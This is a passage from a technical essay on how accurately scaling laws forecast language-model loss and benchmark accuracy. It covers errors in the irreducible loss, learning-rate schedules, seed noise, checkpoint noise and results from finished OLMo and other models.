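Poorly tuned ladder models also make forecasts less accurate. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them at up to 268 million. They chose training settings, or hyperparameters, by random search. With 4 configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible, and the forecast became accurate only with 256. Small models are especially hard to tune. Only 7.9 percent of the configurations tried at 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Careless tuning can therefore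 make the small models look worse than they should relative to the large one, which distorts the slope of the fitted law.

### A small error in the total, a larger one in what training can change

Because the total loss L includes the irreducible loss E, an error that is a fraction ε of the total is a larger fraction of the reducible loss:

error as a share of reducible loss = ε·L/(L − E)

Gadre and colleagues' fitted constants for RedPajama give the 6.9-billion-parameter model a predicted loss of about 2.46 nats, of which 1.84 are irreducible. The multiplier is therefore about 4, so the 0.7 percent error is nearly 3 percent of the reducible loss. On this curve, misjudging the training compute by a little over 20 percent would produce the same error. An error of 4 percent would be 16 percent of the reducible loss, equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of three.

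This calculation assumes E is known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from models whose losses are still far above it. E depends on the test text, so it should be the same whichever collection a model trained on. Gadre and colleagues' three fits, all tested on C4, give values of 1.51, 1.73 and 1.84 nats. The largest estimate is 22 percent above the smallest, yet the fits' predictions for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens are within about 7 percent of one another. Differences in the other constants evidently offset much of the difference in E.

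The other fitted parameters can compensate for an error in E near the ladder, but not far beyond it. Suppose the true curve is L = 1.8 + 1.3·x^(−0.14), where x is compute relative to the largest ladder run. A forecaster who believes E is 1.7 can fit L = 1.7 + 1.4·x^(−0.1325). The two curves agree at the largest ladder run and at one with a hundredth of its compute. They differ by only about 0.1 percent between those runs, but they separate at compute beyond the ladder.

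| Compute relative to largest ladder run | True loss (E = 1.8) | Forecast (E = 1.7) | Error, share of total loss | Error, share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.594 | 3.599 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 times | 2.742 | 2.732 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 300 times | 2.385 | 2.358 | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 times | 2.158 | 2.113 | 2.1% | 12.5% |

With unlimited compute, the forecast is off by the full error in E, 0.1 nats or 5.6 percent. The error grows slowly as a share of the total loss, so a forecaster who checks only the percentage may not notice how much worse the forecast has become.

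Lourie and colleagues observed this divergence when they fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged when extended beyond it, because their estimates of E varied widely.

The uncertainty in E can also reverse a decision. In the same study, the researchers compared two transformer designs that differ in whether normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, comes before or after each layer's main computation. When they gave each design its own E, the second appeared to overtake the first at scales beyond any they had tested. When they assumed both had the same E, the first stayed ahead. They chose the first because it was ahead at the scales they had tested and was easier to tune.

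### From the early part of a run to its end

A developer partway through a training run can forecast its final loss by fitting a power law to the losses of the checkpoints so far and extending it. This forecast is usually too high, because developers reduce the learning rate toward the end of training. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Large steps make quick progress but cause the parameters to bounce from side to side, as if between the walls of a valley. When the steps shrink, the bouncing dies down and the loss drops sharply.

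Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, added this effect to the power law. Their formula for the loss after s training steps is

L(s) = L0 + A·S1^(−α) − C·S2

Here L0, A, C and α are fitted constants. L0 is the loss that the model would approach with endless training at a constant learning rate, not the midpoint of a sigmoid, and C is a coefficient, not compute. S1 is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, which roughly measures how far the parameters have traveled. S2 measures how much the learning rate has fallen and how long the model has had to benefit. With η_i as the learning rate at step i, it is the running total of a quantity m:

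m_i = λ·m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i), and S2 = m_1 + m_2 + … + m_s

Each cut in the learning rate adds to m, and the addition then fades at a rate set by λ. Tissue and colleagues used λ = 0.999, so a cut keeps lowering the loss for roughly a thousand steps. They included this delay because they saw the loss continue its previous trend for a while after the learning rate changed direction.

They fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant learning rate and one with a gradual decay. The result was

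L = 2.628 + 0.429·S1^(−0.550) − 0.411·S2

We can use this fit to calculate the error from extending a power law. Suppose a run of 60,000 steps keeps the learning rate at 0.0002 for the first 48,000 steps, then lowers it linearly to zero. A power law fitted to the first 48,000 steps matches them perfectly and predicts a final loss of 2.737, but the full formula gives 2.669. The forecast is 2.6 percent too high, even though it covers only the last fifth of the run. The loss falls by 0.083 in that fifth, almost six times the 0.014 that the power law predicts.

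Tissue and colleagues tested the formula by predicting the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with learning-rate schedules they hadn't used in the fit, and the average error was about 0.2 percent. One schedule raised and lowered the learning rate several times, which neither of the fitted runs had done. The result is impressive, but the task was narrow because the model, data and peak learning rate were unchanged and the new runs were only three times as long as the fitted ones. The researchers also report good predictions in other settings, including a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for ten times as long as the runs in the fit.

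In Tissue and colleagues' experiments, reducing the learning rate late in training lowered the loss more in larger models, so they multiplied S2 by a power of the number of parameters. A forecaster who measured the drop in a small model and subtracted the same amount from a large model's loss would predict too high a loss.

*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) develops the idea further with a law that predicts full loss curves, even for schedules with sudden jumps, from fewer than three training runs. The paper contrasts this with laws for final loss under one fixed schedule, which need more than ten. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) applies S2 to models trained on images and text. It fits a law at a constant learning rate, then subtracts a term proportional to S2. The size of that term depends on the mix of training data and,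 for the loss on text, on model size. For the loss on image captions, the reduction is about the same at every model size.

Choshen and colleagues were more optimistic about forecasting from partial runs. They ignored the learning rate, fitted the ordinary power law to checkpoints, and found they could generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training. The two results are compatible, because an error of 2.6 percent would be good by their standard, and they compared their forecasts with checkpoints from well before the end of training as well as the last ones. They also suggest that leaving out the learning rate may explain some of their formula's poor fit.

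The same problem affects ladders of small runs. Lourie and colleagues found that reducing the learning rate at the end of each run, instead of keeping it constant, cut the mean squared error of their forecasts by 98 percent, so the typical error fell to about a seventh of its former size.

### The same run with another seed

The random seed determines a network's starting parameters and often the order of the training data, so loss varies from one seed to another. Choshen and colleagues put this variation at up to 3.5 or 4 percent, and treat it as a limit on how accurate a forecast can be.

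These figures are at the high end, and the variation in a well-controlled run is probably much smaller. If the final loss varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3.5 percent, even a perfect forecast of the average loss would come within 0.7 percent of a particular run's loss only about one time in six. Both of Gadre and colleagues' main forecasts were within 0.7 percent, and Marin's was closer. These forecasts are too few to estimate seed variation precisely, but their accuracy makes a typical value of several percent unlikely.

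Choshen and colleagues give no corresponding figure for accuracy, but the sigmoids from the previous section give a rough estimate. If the task loss varied by 3.5 percent between seeds, accuracy at each sigmoid's midpoint would vary by about 6 points on HellaSwag and 2 on MMLU. If the loss varied by 0.5 percent, HellaSwag accuracy would vary by less than a point. Accuracy can vary more than this, because two models with the same loss may get different questions right.

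Chance differences between ladder models can also add error to a forecast. Choshen and colleagues found that one unusual model, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, could make the forecast for a larger model worse, and that testing the fit on held-out ladder models didn't reveal the problem. They recommend training models of more sizes, at least five to be safe, instead of training each size with several seeds.

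If E were known, the effect of this noise would be easy to calculate. The logarithm of the reducible loss would then be a straight line in u, the logarithm of compute, and the standard formula for linear regression would apply. For n ladder models whose log losses have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the forecast at u* is

σ·√(1/n + (u* − ū)²/Σ(u_i − ū)²)

where ū is the ladder's average u. For five models spaced evenly over a thousandfold range of compute, the square root is 1.1 at 10 times the largest model's compute, 1.7 at 300 times and 2.4 at 10,000 times. Noise of 1 percent in the ladder's reducible losses would thus become an error of 1.7 percent in the target's reducible loss at 300 times the compute, or about 0.4 percent of the total loss if a quarter of it is reducible. Noise alone therefore does limited damage, even over long distances. It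 does more when the forecaster has to estimate E from the same few noisy runs.

### Ranges for a loss forecast

The usual intervals for a loss forecast can be misleading. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the intervals in the original Chinchilla paper were implausibly narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei attribute this to an optimizer that stopped too early on the resampled data used to calculate the intervals.

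Mlodozeniec and Frei's own method finds the full range of forecasts from curves that fit the ladder almost equally well. They first rewrite the power law so that increasing any parameter raises every predicted loss. The lowest and highest corners of any block of parameter values then give the block's lowest and highest predictions. A computer can discard a block if none of its curves could fit the ladder well, split the rest, and repeat. To find the top of the range, it always works on the block with the highest possible forecast for the target, and stops when every curve in that block fits well enough. The method guarantees that no well-fitting curve within the search limits gives a forecast outside the range.

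For a law with three parameters, each end of the range took less than a minute to compute. The five-parameter law for model size and data took too much computation at the required precision, so the researchers used an ordinary search to look for extreme fits to real ladders, and the true ranges may be wider. Even the narrowest range, the 14-fold difference in compute described earlier, is large. On the example curve with E = 1.8, a 14-fold change in compute around 300 times that of the ladder's largest run changes the loss by 8 to 10 percent.

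One of the four ladders was Delphi, for which Marin's forecast was off by only 0.2 percent. A best fit can be accurate even when other curves fit the same data and give very different predictions, so one successful forecast is weak evidence that the ladder's data ruled out other answers. But the ranges have no stated probability, and they include extreme curves that a forecaster might reasonably reject. They also leave out random variation between training runs, because each point on these ladders comes from a single run. A developer who needs a prediction interval for the loss would have to account for that variation separately.

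### Error by setting and distance

The table below gives absolute errors as a share of total loss. If an error of 0.7 percent carried over to task loss, it would shift a HellaSwag forecast at the midpoint by 1.3 points, and a forecast on the hypothetical steep benchmark from the previous section by 6 to 7 points.

| Setting | Distance | Error in loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models to large, forecast registered in advance | 300 times the compute | 0.2% | Marin |
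| Small models to large, web text | About 300 times the compute | 0.7% for each of two models | Gadre and colleagues |
| Small models to large, text like the training data | About 300 times the compute | 15.4% (worst case) | Gadre and colleagues |
| English-trained models, German text | About 40 times the compute | 7.6% (worst case) | Gadre and colleagues |
| Published model families | Varies | 4% (best typically obtained) | Choshen and colleagues |
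| One smaller model to OLMo 7B | 7 times the parameters | Under 1% | Choshen and colleagues |
| One smaller model to OPT 175B | 6, 13 and 20 times the parameters | 15%, 25% and 37% | Choshen and colleagues |
| Short runs to longer ones, learning rate included | 3 times the steps | 0.2% on average | Tissue and colleagues |
| Early part of a run to its end, learning rate ignored | Last fifth of the run | 2.6% | Calculated from Tissue and colleagues' fit |
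| Same run, another seed | None | Up to 3.5–4% | Choshen and colleagues |

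## Forecasts checked against finished models

In tests by three developers, two-step forecasts missed the accuracy of finished models by 4 to 5 percentage points on average, and by about 10 points on the worst benchmarks. Both the loss forecast and the curve contributed errors, which could add up or cancel out. The choice of loss also matters, because one reasonable choice makes the curve for an ordinary benchmark nearly as steep as the steep hypothetical one described earlier.

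### A ladder for 1 percent of the compute

Bhagia and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests. They forecast the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). One has 7 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and trained on 5 trillion. The ladder of smaller models had sizes of 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each trained four times, with 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, these 16 runs took about 5.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, just under 1 percent of the compute used to train the two OLMo 2 models.

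The smaller target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, and the larger target about 190 times. Both targets also trained on more tokens per parameter than any ladder model, roughly 570 for the smaller and 380 for the larger. Developers train models this long because a small model trained on more text takes less compute to run than a larger one of equal quality. The forecast therefore depends on the power law holding at ratios of data to model size above any in the ladder.

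The study reports errors for each step and for the whole forecast. The loss error is the difference between the target's forecast and measured task loss. To get the curve error, the researchers put the target's measured loss into the sigmoid and compared the result with its measured accuracy. The chained error, which covers the whole forecast, uses the forecast loss instead, so it is the error a developer would experience.

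On four of the eight benchmarks, the chained forecast was within 2 points of the measured accuracy for both targets. The average error across all eight was about 4 points, so the other four must have averaged about 6 points or more. The overall average therefore describes neither group well. A developer would find the method excellent for the first four benchmarks but hard to plan around for the others.

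### Two errors in the same direction

On ARC-Challenge, one of the difficult benchmarks, the loss forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 7.0 percent and the chained accuracy forecast was off by 10.4 points. The accuracy error was 16.9 percent of the true accuracy, which implies a true accuracy of about 61.5 percent. The loss-to-accuracy curve contributed about 4.7 points of the error, and the loss forecast contributed the remaining 5.7.

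The slope formula gives the same figure for the effect of the loss error. At the midpoint of the ARC-Challenge curve, each percent of error in the loss moves the accuracy forecast by 0.82 points, so a 7.0 percent error moves it by 5.7 points. The forecast was poor because the loss error was large and the curve was wrong in the same direction, not because the sigmoid amplified the loss error unexpectedly.

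The published curve fits these figures best if the forecast was too pessimistic. In that case, the forecast loss would be about 0.80 bits per byte, which corresponds to 51 percent accuracy on the curve, and the model's true loss would be about 0.75, which corresponds to 57 percent. A developer would have expected a model that answered half the questions correctly and received one that answered more than 60 percent correctly.

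This reconstruction is approximate because the published parameters are rounded. Rounding the midpoint L0 to two decimal places can shift a calculated accuracy by 0.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 points on HellaSwag. Rounding matters less for the difference between two points on the same curve, so the 5.7 points due to the loss are more reliable than the individual accuracies. On the benchmarks where the forecasts were within 2 points, the rounded parameters are too imprecise to work out where the error came from.

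If the same two errors had gone in opposite directions, the chained forecast would have missed by only 1 point. The developer would have concluded that the method worked, even though the loss would still have been off by 7 percent and the curve by almost 5 points. On Social IQa, the errors of the two steps did partly cancel, and the chained error was smaller than the larger of the two. An accurate chained forecast is therefore weak evidence that either step is accurate, and the errors may not cancel for the next model.

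On CommonsenseQA, the loss forecast was worse than on ARC-Challenge, with an error of 11.7 percent, but the accuracy forecast was off by only 4.2 percent. CommonsenseQA has the gentlest of the eight curves relative to its midpoint loss. Even so, an 11.7 percent loss error would move the accuracy forecast by more than 6 points at the midpoint. The effect is smaller for a model well above the midpoint, because the curve is flatter there and the loss is lower, so the same percentage error is fewer bits. For a model that scores 75 percent, the same error moves the forecast by a little over 3 points, or 4 to 5 percent of the accuracy, which is close to the 4.2 percent that Bhagia and colleagues found.

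A developer who judged the forecasts by their loss errors would have wrongly trusted the ARC-Challenge forecast more than the CommonsenseQA forecast. Judging an accuracy forecast also requires the slope of the curve relating loss to accuracy at the target model's position.

### A loss that compares the answers

Task loss has a weakness as a predictor of accuracy, because a multiple-choice score depends on whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. A model can learn to assign higher probability to all the answers without getting better at picking the correct one. Bhagia and colleagues therefore also tried task cross-entropy.

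Task cross-entropy converts the model's scores for the offered answers into probabilities that add up to 1, then takes the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. If the model scores m answers equally, each gets a probability of 1/m and the loss is ln m, which is 0.69 nats for two answers and 1.39 nats for four.

In PIQA, models choose between two ways of doing an everyday physical task, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy is at that level when the task cross-entropy is 0.69, and it rises to 83 percent when the cross-entropy falls to 0.65. If a developer forecasts 0.67 and the forecast could be off by 3 percent in either direction, the developer would know only that accuracy will be roughly between 50 and 83 percent.

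The range is so narrow because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher probability, while cross-entropy depends on how much probability the correct answer gets. A loss of 0.65 nats corresponds to a probability of 52 percent for the correct answer. A model can therefore answer 83 percent of the questions correctly while typically dividing the probability almost evenly between the two answers.

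One would expect margins this small if the scores are averages per character, as is common in ranked classification. Suppose both answers are 60 characters long and the model gives the correct one a log-probability that is higher by 0.088 nats per character. The difference over the whole answer is 5.3 nats, which makes the correct answer about 200 times as probable. After division by length, the odds are only 1.09 to 1, or 52 percent against 48, so the loss is still close to its value at chance. The loss would be near zero only if the margin were several nats per character.

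Most of the loss therefore remains as accuracy improves, much like the irreducible part of pretraining loss. Between losses of 0.69 and 0.65, PIQA accuracy changes by an average of about 5 points for each 1 percent change in the loss, roughly nine times the sensitivity at the midpoint of the curve based on task loss. If the accuracy ceiling is 100 percent, k·L0 must be at least about 40, compared with 4.8 for PIQA with task loss and 50 for the hypothetical steep benchmark. The same questions and models can therefore produce a gentle curve or a very steep one, depending on which loss the forecaster chooses.

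On PIQA, an error of 0.6 percent in the forecast of the 13-billion-parameter model's task cross-entropy became an error of 2.9 percent in the forecast of its accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a cross-entropy error of 4.7 percent became an accuracy error of 19.5 percent. The table compares these cases with the two task-loss forecasts described above. The ratio of accuracy error to cross-entropy error includes the curve error, so it doesn't measure sensitivity alone.

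| Benchmark | Loss used | Loss error | Chained error, relative to accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Task loss | 11.7% | 4.2% | 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Task loss | 7.0% | 16.9% | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Task cross-entropy | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1 |
| PIQA | Task cross-entropy | 0.6% | 2.9% | 4.8 |

A higher ratio doesn't by itself make task cross-entropy a bad choice, because its percentage errors also tend to be smaller. The 0.6 percent error on PIQA is about 0.004 nats, which is 9 percent of the difference between the loss at chance and the loss at 83 percent accuracy. The loss forecast was ordinary by that measure, and it looked excellent only because most of the loss hardly changes. Intermediate losses should be judged by the error in the final accuracy forecast, because percentage errors in two different losses are not comparable.

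A curve can fit the data closely and still give a poor accuracy forecast. Apple's *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* compared several candidates for the intermediate quantity, including the log-probability of the answer, evaluation loss and the Brier score (a squared error in predicted probabilities). Logistic curves fitted accuracy about equally well for all of them, with R² above 0.95, and the researchers conclude that developers can choose whichever is most convenient. But a close fit shows only that accuracy closely follows the quantity. If the quantity has a narrow range, a small error in forecasting it can still cause a large error in the accuracy forecast.

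### General text loss as the intermediate

A developer could also skip benchmark-specific losses and convert the loss on ordinary web text, such as C4, directly into accuracy. This loss is much easier to forecast, with errors of 0.2 to 0.7 percent at 300 times the compute, whereas Bhagia and colleagues' task-loss forecasts missed by 7.0 percent on ARC-Challenge and 11.7 percent on CommonsenseQA. Bhagia and colleagues nevertheless start from the premise that standard power laws for language modeling loss can't model benchmark accuracy well enough. The difficulty is in converting the loss into accuracy, which requires models with equal loss on web text to have equal accuracy on the benchmark.

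Models with the same loss sometimes have the same benchmark accuracy, at least on average. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots mean accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, against loss on held-out text. Runs with different model sizes and ways of stretching a limited supply of training data all fall on one curve. An average over five benchmarks is a lenient test, though, because a model that is unusually good at one and unusually bad at another can still land on the curve.

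Results on individual benchmarks have been less reassuring. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ByteDance models that had reached the same training loss. On C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam benchmark, smaller models could outperform larger ones. On GSM8K, models trained with a gradually falling learning rate always scored below models trained with a constant one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a lower learning rate favors memorization over generalization. Another possible explanation is that a falling learning rate lowers the loss quickly, as Tissue and colleagues found, so the model reaches a given loss after seeing less text.

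Either explanation is a problem for forecasts made from a ladder of small models. A small model has to train much longer than a large one to reach the same loss, so a curve fitted to small models may overestimate the accuracy of a large one. The forecaster can reduce the learning-rate problem by using only finished runs that share one schedule, but the ladder models will always be smaller than the target model.

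*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested general text loss as a predictor of accuracy within a single training run. The researchers fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and forecast its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into the run. One curve used loss on web text, and another used compute, measured by the number of steps. Quantities tailored to each benchmark predicted accuracy better than either. The researchers attribute this to loss and compute having no connection to the particular task, which makes their relation to accuracy more likely to drift as training continues. The drift remained even though the test involved only one model size.

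General text loss is easier to forecast than a loss closely tied to the benchmark, but it is a looser guide to benchmark accuracy. Using it moves much of the uncertainty from forecasting the loss to converting that loss into accuracy. A developer who reports only the error of the loss forecast would miss this uncertainty.

### Noise between checkpoints

Benchmark scores fluctuate between checkpoints late in training, even though the model is changing little. Bhagia and colleagues found that benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more also had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82 across eight benchmarks. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent interval for the correlation would run from about 0.3 to 0.97 if the benchmarks were independent.

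Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, repeated the comparison on 30 tasks, including mathematics and programming. They used Bhagia and colleagues' ladder and method to forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy. They measured noise as the relative standard deviation of the model's score over its last 30 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart. Noise had a correlation of 0.65 with forecast error, so it statistically accounts for about 43 percent of the variation in error between tasks. This weaker correlation is probably closer to the truth than the earlier one because it comes from almost four times as many tasks.

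Benchmarks with noisy scores are probably noisy in the ladder models too, which would make the fitted curves less certain, and extrapolation would magnify that uncertainty. This is a more likely cause of the large misses than noise in the target's final score, which is too small to cause them directly. In Heineman and colleagues' models with about 1 billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed within a 1.7-point range across the last 30 checkpoints, while the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model missed by 10.4 points.

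Noise in the target matters more when the miss is small. Heineman and colleagues conjecture that this noise sets a lower limit on forecast error, which a forecast can beat only by luck. In their test, the forecasts for Social IQa, MMLU, the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and the programming benchmark MBPP+ all had errors of about 2 to 3 percent, but the benchmarks had different amounts of noise. An error much larger than the noise reflects a real fault in the forecast, but if the two are similar, another checkpoint from the same run might have made the forecast look perfect or twice as bad.

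Checkpoint noise can also be used to estimate how much results vary between random seeds, without training a model several times. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of about 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with the training data in different orders. Across benchmarks, the variation between these models correlated closely with the noise among the final checkpoints of a single run, with R² of 0.82 for the starting parameters and 0.86 for the data order.

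A developer can't measure noise in the target model's scores before training it, so to get an early warning, the developer has to measure noise on the ladder models and assume that the same benchmarks will be noisy for the target. Low noise doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, because a benchmark's curve can still be badly placed.

### Saving on the ladder

Bhagia and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to get worse when they used less compute and trained fewer ladder models. By the estimate above, leaving out the four runs with 1.3 billion parameters would save 69 percent of the ladder's compute, but the largest remaining model would have 760 million parameters. The 7-billion-parameter target would then be 9 times as large as the largest ladder model instead of 5 times, and the 13-billion-parameter target 17 times instead of 10.

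The large runs are also the most likely to score above chance. Marin reports that its Delphi models score near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs. Only two of Bhagia and colleagues' 16 ladder runs used that much compute. Their ladder could work at such small scale because it used ranked classification on fairly easy questions. Marin forecasts MMLU, the programming benchmark HumanEval and GSM8K, and fits its sigmoid to a pool of outside models instead.

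In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Apple's researchers likewise found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between benchmarks. Fits below that threshold can be brittle, and two-step fits were more sensitive than direct fits to the choice of cutoff. A ladder that uses 1 percent of the target's compute may therefore be enough for one benchmark and useless for another. For harder benchmarks, the compute the ladder needs depends less on the size of the target than on how much compute it takes before the benchmark begins to give a signal.

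### Other model families

Xu and colleagues tested forecasts on harder benchmarks and a much larger model. They trained nine models, ranging from 122 million to 70 billion parameters, with the same architecture and data distribution. They then used the eight smaller models to forecast the performance of the largest. The two-step method in their comparison first predicted the model's general loss and then converted that loss into accuracy. They also applied this method to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network, 32 billion parameters, for each token.

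| Benchmark | Content | Error, 70B model (points) | Error, 32B mixture-of-experts model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 9.4 | – |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 5.6 | – |
| MBPP | Short programs | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 2.3 | 4.5 |
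| AGIEval | Human exams | 1.4 | 7.2 |

The two-step method's forecasts for the 70-billion-parameter model were off by an average of 5.3 points. Xu and colleagues call a forecast accurate if its error is below 2 points and invalid if it is above 5, so the method was accurate on one benchmark and invalid on six. It underestimated how high the model's accuracy would go on MATH and MMLU-Pro, which is expected when results from weak models don't determine the curve's maximum. A method that sorts questions by difficulty before fitting had an average error of 1.6 points, so the accuracy could be predicted from small models.

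Errors on the same benchmark differed greatly between the two targets. AGIEval had the best forecast for the 70-billion-parameter model and the worst for the mixture-of-experts model, while MATH and TriviaQA went from large errors to very small ones. The change of architecture may explain some of this, but the same pattern would also appear if errors in the loss and the curve sometimes add and sometimes cancel. One accurate forecast therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is easy to predict.

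In Apple's test, the two-step forecast with a logistic curve was off by an average of 4.7 points, or 6.4 percent of the accuracy, across 12 benchmarks and models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. This error is slightly larger than Bhagia and colleagues' 4 points, even though Apple's forecast extrapolated much less far. However, Apple's benchmarks were more varied and included mathematics and programming problems for which the model must write out its own answer.

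Average errors of 4, 4.7 and 5.3 points from three separate families make about 5 points a sensible first guess for the error of a new two-step forecast. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the studies differ in their benchmarks, their intermediate losses and how far they extrapolate. The two higher figures may be somewhat pessimistic, because they come from researchers who were proposing a different method and had less reason than Bhagia and colleagues to tune the two-step method carefully. Bhagia and colleagues could compare design choices by their errors on the same two targets, so the reported errors for their chosen design may be a little too low.

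The average is a poor guide to the worst case, as van Adrichem and colleagues' misses of 16 to 24 points on GSM8K show.

### Easy benchmarks and a single data mix

The benchmarks in the ladder study limit what can be concluded from its results about forecasts of new capabilities. All eight use a ranked-classification format, in which the model chooses from a short list of answers, and small models already do better than guessing on most of them. None of the eight tests the case that worries a safety team, where the small models all fail and the large one succeeds. They also don't include problems where one mistake in a long chain of steps makes the answer wrong.

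The 16 forecasts, covering eight benchmarks for each of two target models, also provide less evidence than 16 independent tests would. Both models belong to the same family, and their forecasts use the same fitted curves. If a curve is too low for the 7-billion-parameter model, it is probably too low for the 13-billion-parameter model too. Heineman and colleagues cover a wider range of benchmarks, with 30 tasks, but they use the same ladder and one of the same target models.

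Results from a single model family can't show whether a curve would still hold if the training data changed. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that models' loss on one kind of text is related to their loss on another by a power law, whose shape depends mainly on the pretraining data. For example, a model trained on more scientific text might have a lower loss on science questions than another model with the same general loss. A forecaster who uses general text loss would then need a new curve for each data mix. Task loss should be less affected, since it already reflects how well the model has learned the subject, but the first step would still need a new ladder.

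This limitation matters because developers often use forecasts to choose training data. Meta, for example, selected Llama 3's pretraining data mix with a method similar to the one it used to forecast the model's accuracy, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

### From accurate forecasts to good decisions

Forecasts with an average error of 5 points could still identify the better of two data mixes that differ by 2 points, if the forecasts for both mixes were wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Otherwise, the error could lead the developer to choose the worse mix. Tests on one or two finished models can't show whether the errors match, because they don't include the model that the developer would have trained on the other mix.

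*DataDecide* (2025) criticizes earlier work for validating its methods by a low forecast error on a few large models, or by the good performance of the one model the developer chose to train. Finding out how small an error must be to allow a correct decision requires comparable models trained on many datasets. The project trained models ranging from 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text, and checked how often small models correctly predicted which of two collections would give the better large model.

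The simplest method was to rank the collections by the results of models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters. According to Ai2, this picked the better collection about 80 percent of the time. Forecasts based on scaling laws, which fit a curve through several model sizes, did no better. The targets had only 1 billion parameters, so the ranking had less room to change as models grew than it would in a frontier training run. A ranking also doesn't predict how accurate the finished model will be.

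## Evidence from individual questions: why curves are steep or blurred

A benchmark's accuracy is an average over its questions, so results on individual questions help explain the shape of its curve. The curve is steep if models start answering most of the questions correctly at about the same loss. It is blurred because multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong answers, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure. On some benchmarks, accuracy also rises suddenly, and near such a rise, training runs that differ only in random seed can end with very different scores.

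### Question thresholds and the shape of the curve

Suppose a model answers a question correctly whenever its loss is below a threshold specific to that question. Accuracy at a given loss is then the share of questions with thresholds above that loss. The benchmark's curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, read from high loss to low, and its steepness at any loss is the density of thresholds there.

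Suppose two benchmarks each have ten questions whose answers can't be guessed. The thresholds run from 0.755 to 0.845 bits per byte in steps of 0.01 on the first benchmark, and from 0.35 to 1.25 in steps of 0.1 on the second.

| Loss (bits per byte) | Accuracy, similar thresholds | Accuracy, varied thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.824 (3% above forecast) | 30% | 50% |
| 0.800 (forecast) | 50% | 50% |
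| 0.776 (3% below forecast) | 70% | 50% |
| 0.700 | 100% | 60% |

The forecast score is 50 percent for both benchmarks. A 3 percent error in the loss changes the first score by 20 points but doesn't change the second.

A sigmoid corresponds to thresholds with a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve and has a standard deviation of about 1.8/k. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation is 0.14 bits per byte, or 18 percent of the midpoint loss. On MMLU, which mixes high school, college and professional exams, it is 61 percent of the midpoint loss. The hypothetical steep benchmark from earlier would need questions so alike that the standard deviation of their thresholds was under 4 percent of the midpoint loss.

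*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability, likewise treats a benchmark's slope as a measure of how much its tasks vary in difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each question from many models' answers, then measures how far the distribution of difficulties is from uniform. If the thresholds were uniformly distributed, the curve would be a straight line, so no forecast could fall in a steep region.

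Real questions rarely have such clean thresholds. A model may get a question right at one loss and wrong at a slightly lower one. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore gives the boundary between failure and success on each question a width as well as a position, and tests whether stronger models do better on that question. If all the boundaries have a similar width, the variance of the benchmark's curve is the variance of the thresholds plus the variance within a single boundary. This makes the 0.14 bits per byte for HellaSwag an upper limit on how much its thresholds vary.

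Questions of similar difficulty don't guarantee a steep curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* describes benchmarks whose questions are nearly uniform in difficulty but provide little information about a model's ability at any level. One would expect this if no question sharply separates strong models from weak ones.

### From log-probability to accuracy

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point at which a benchmark score stops following scale. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded every model's result on every question. For each question, they calculated how consistently the result rose with training compute within each family.

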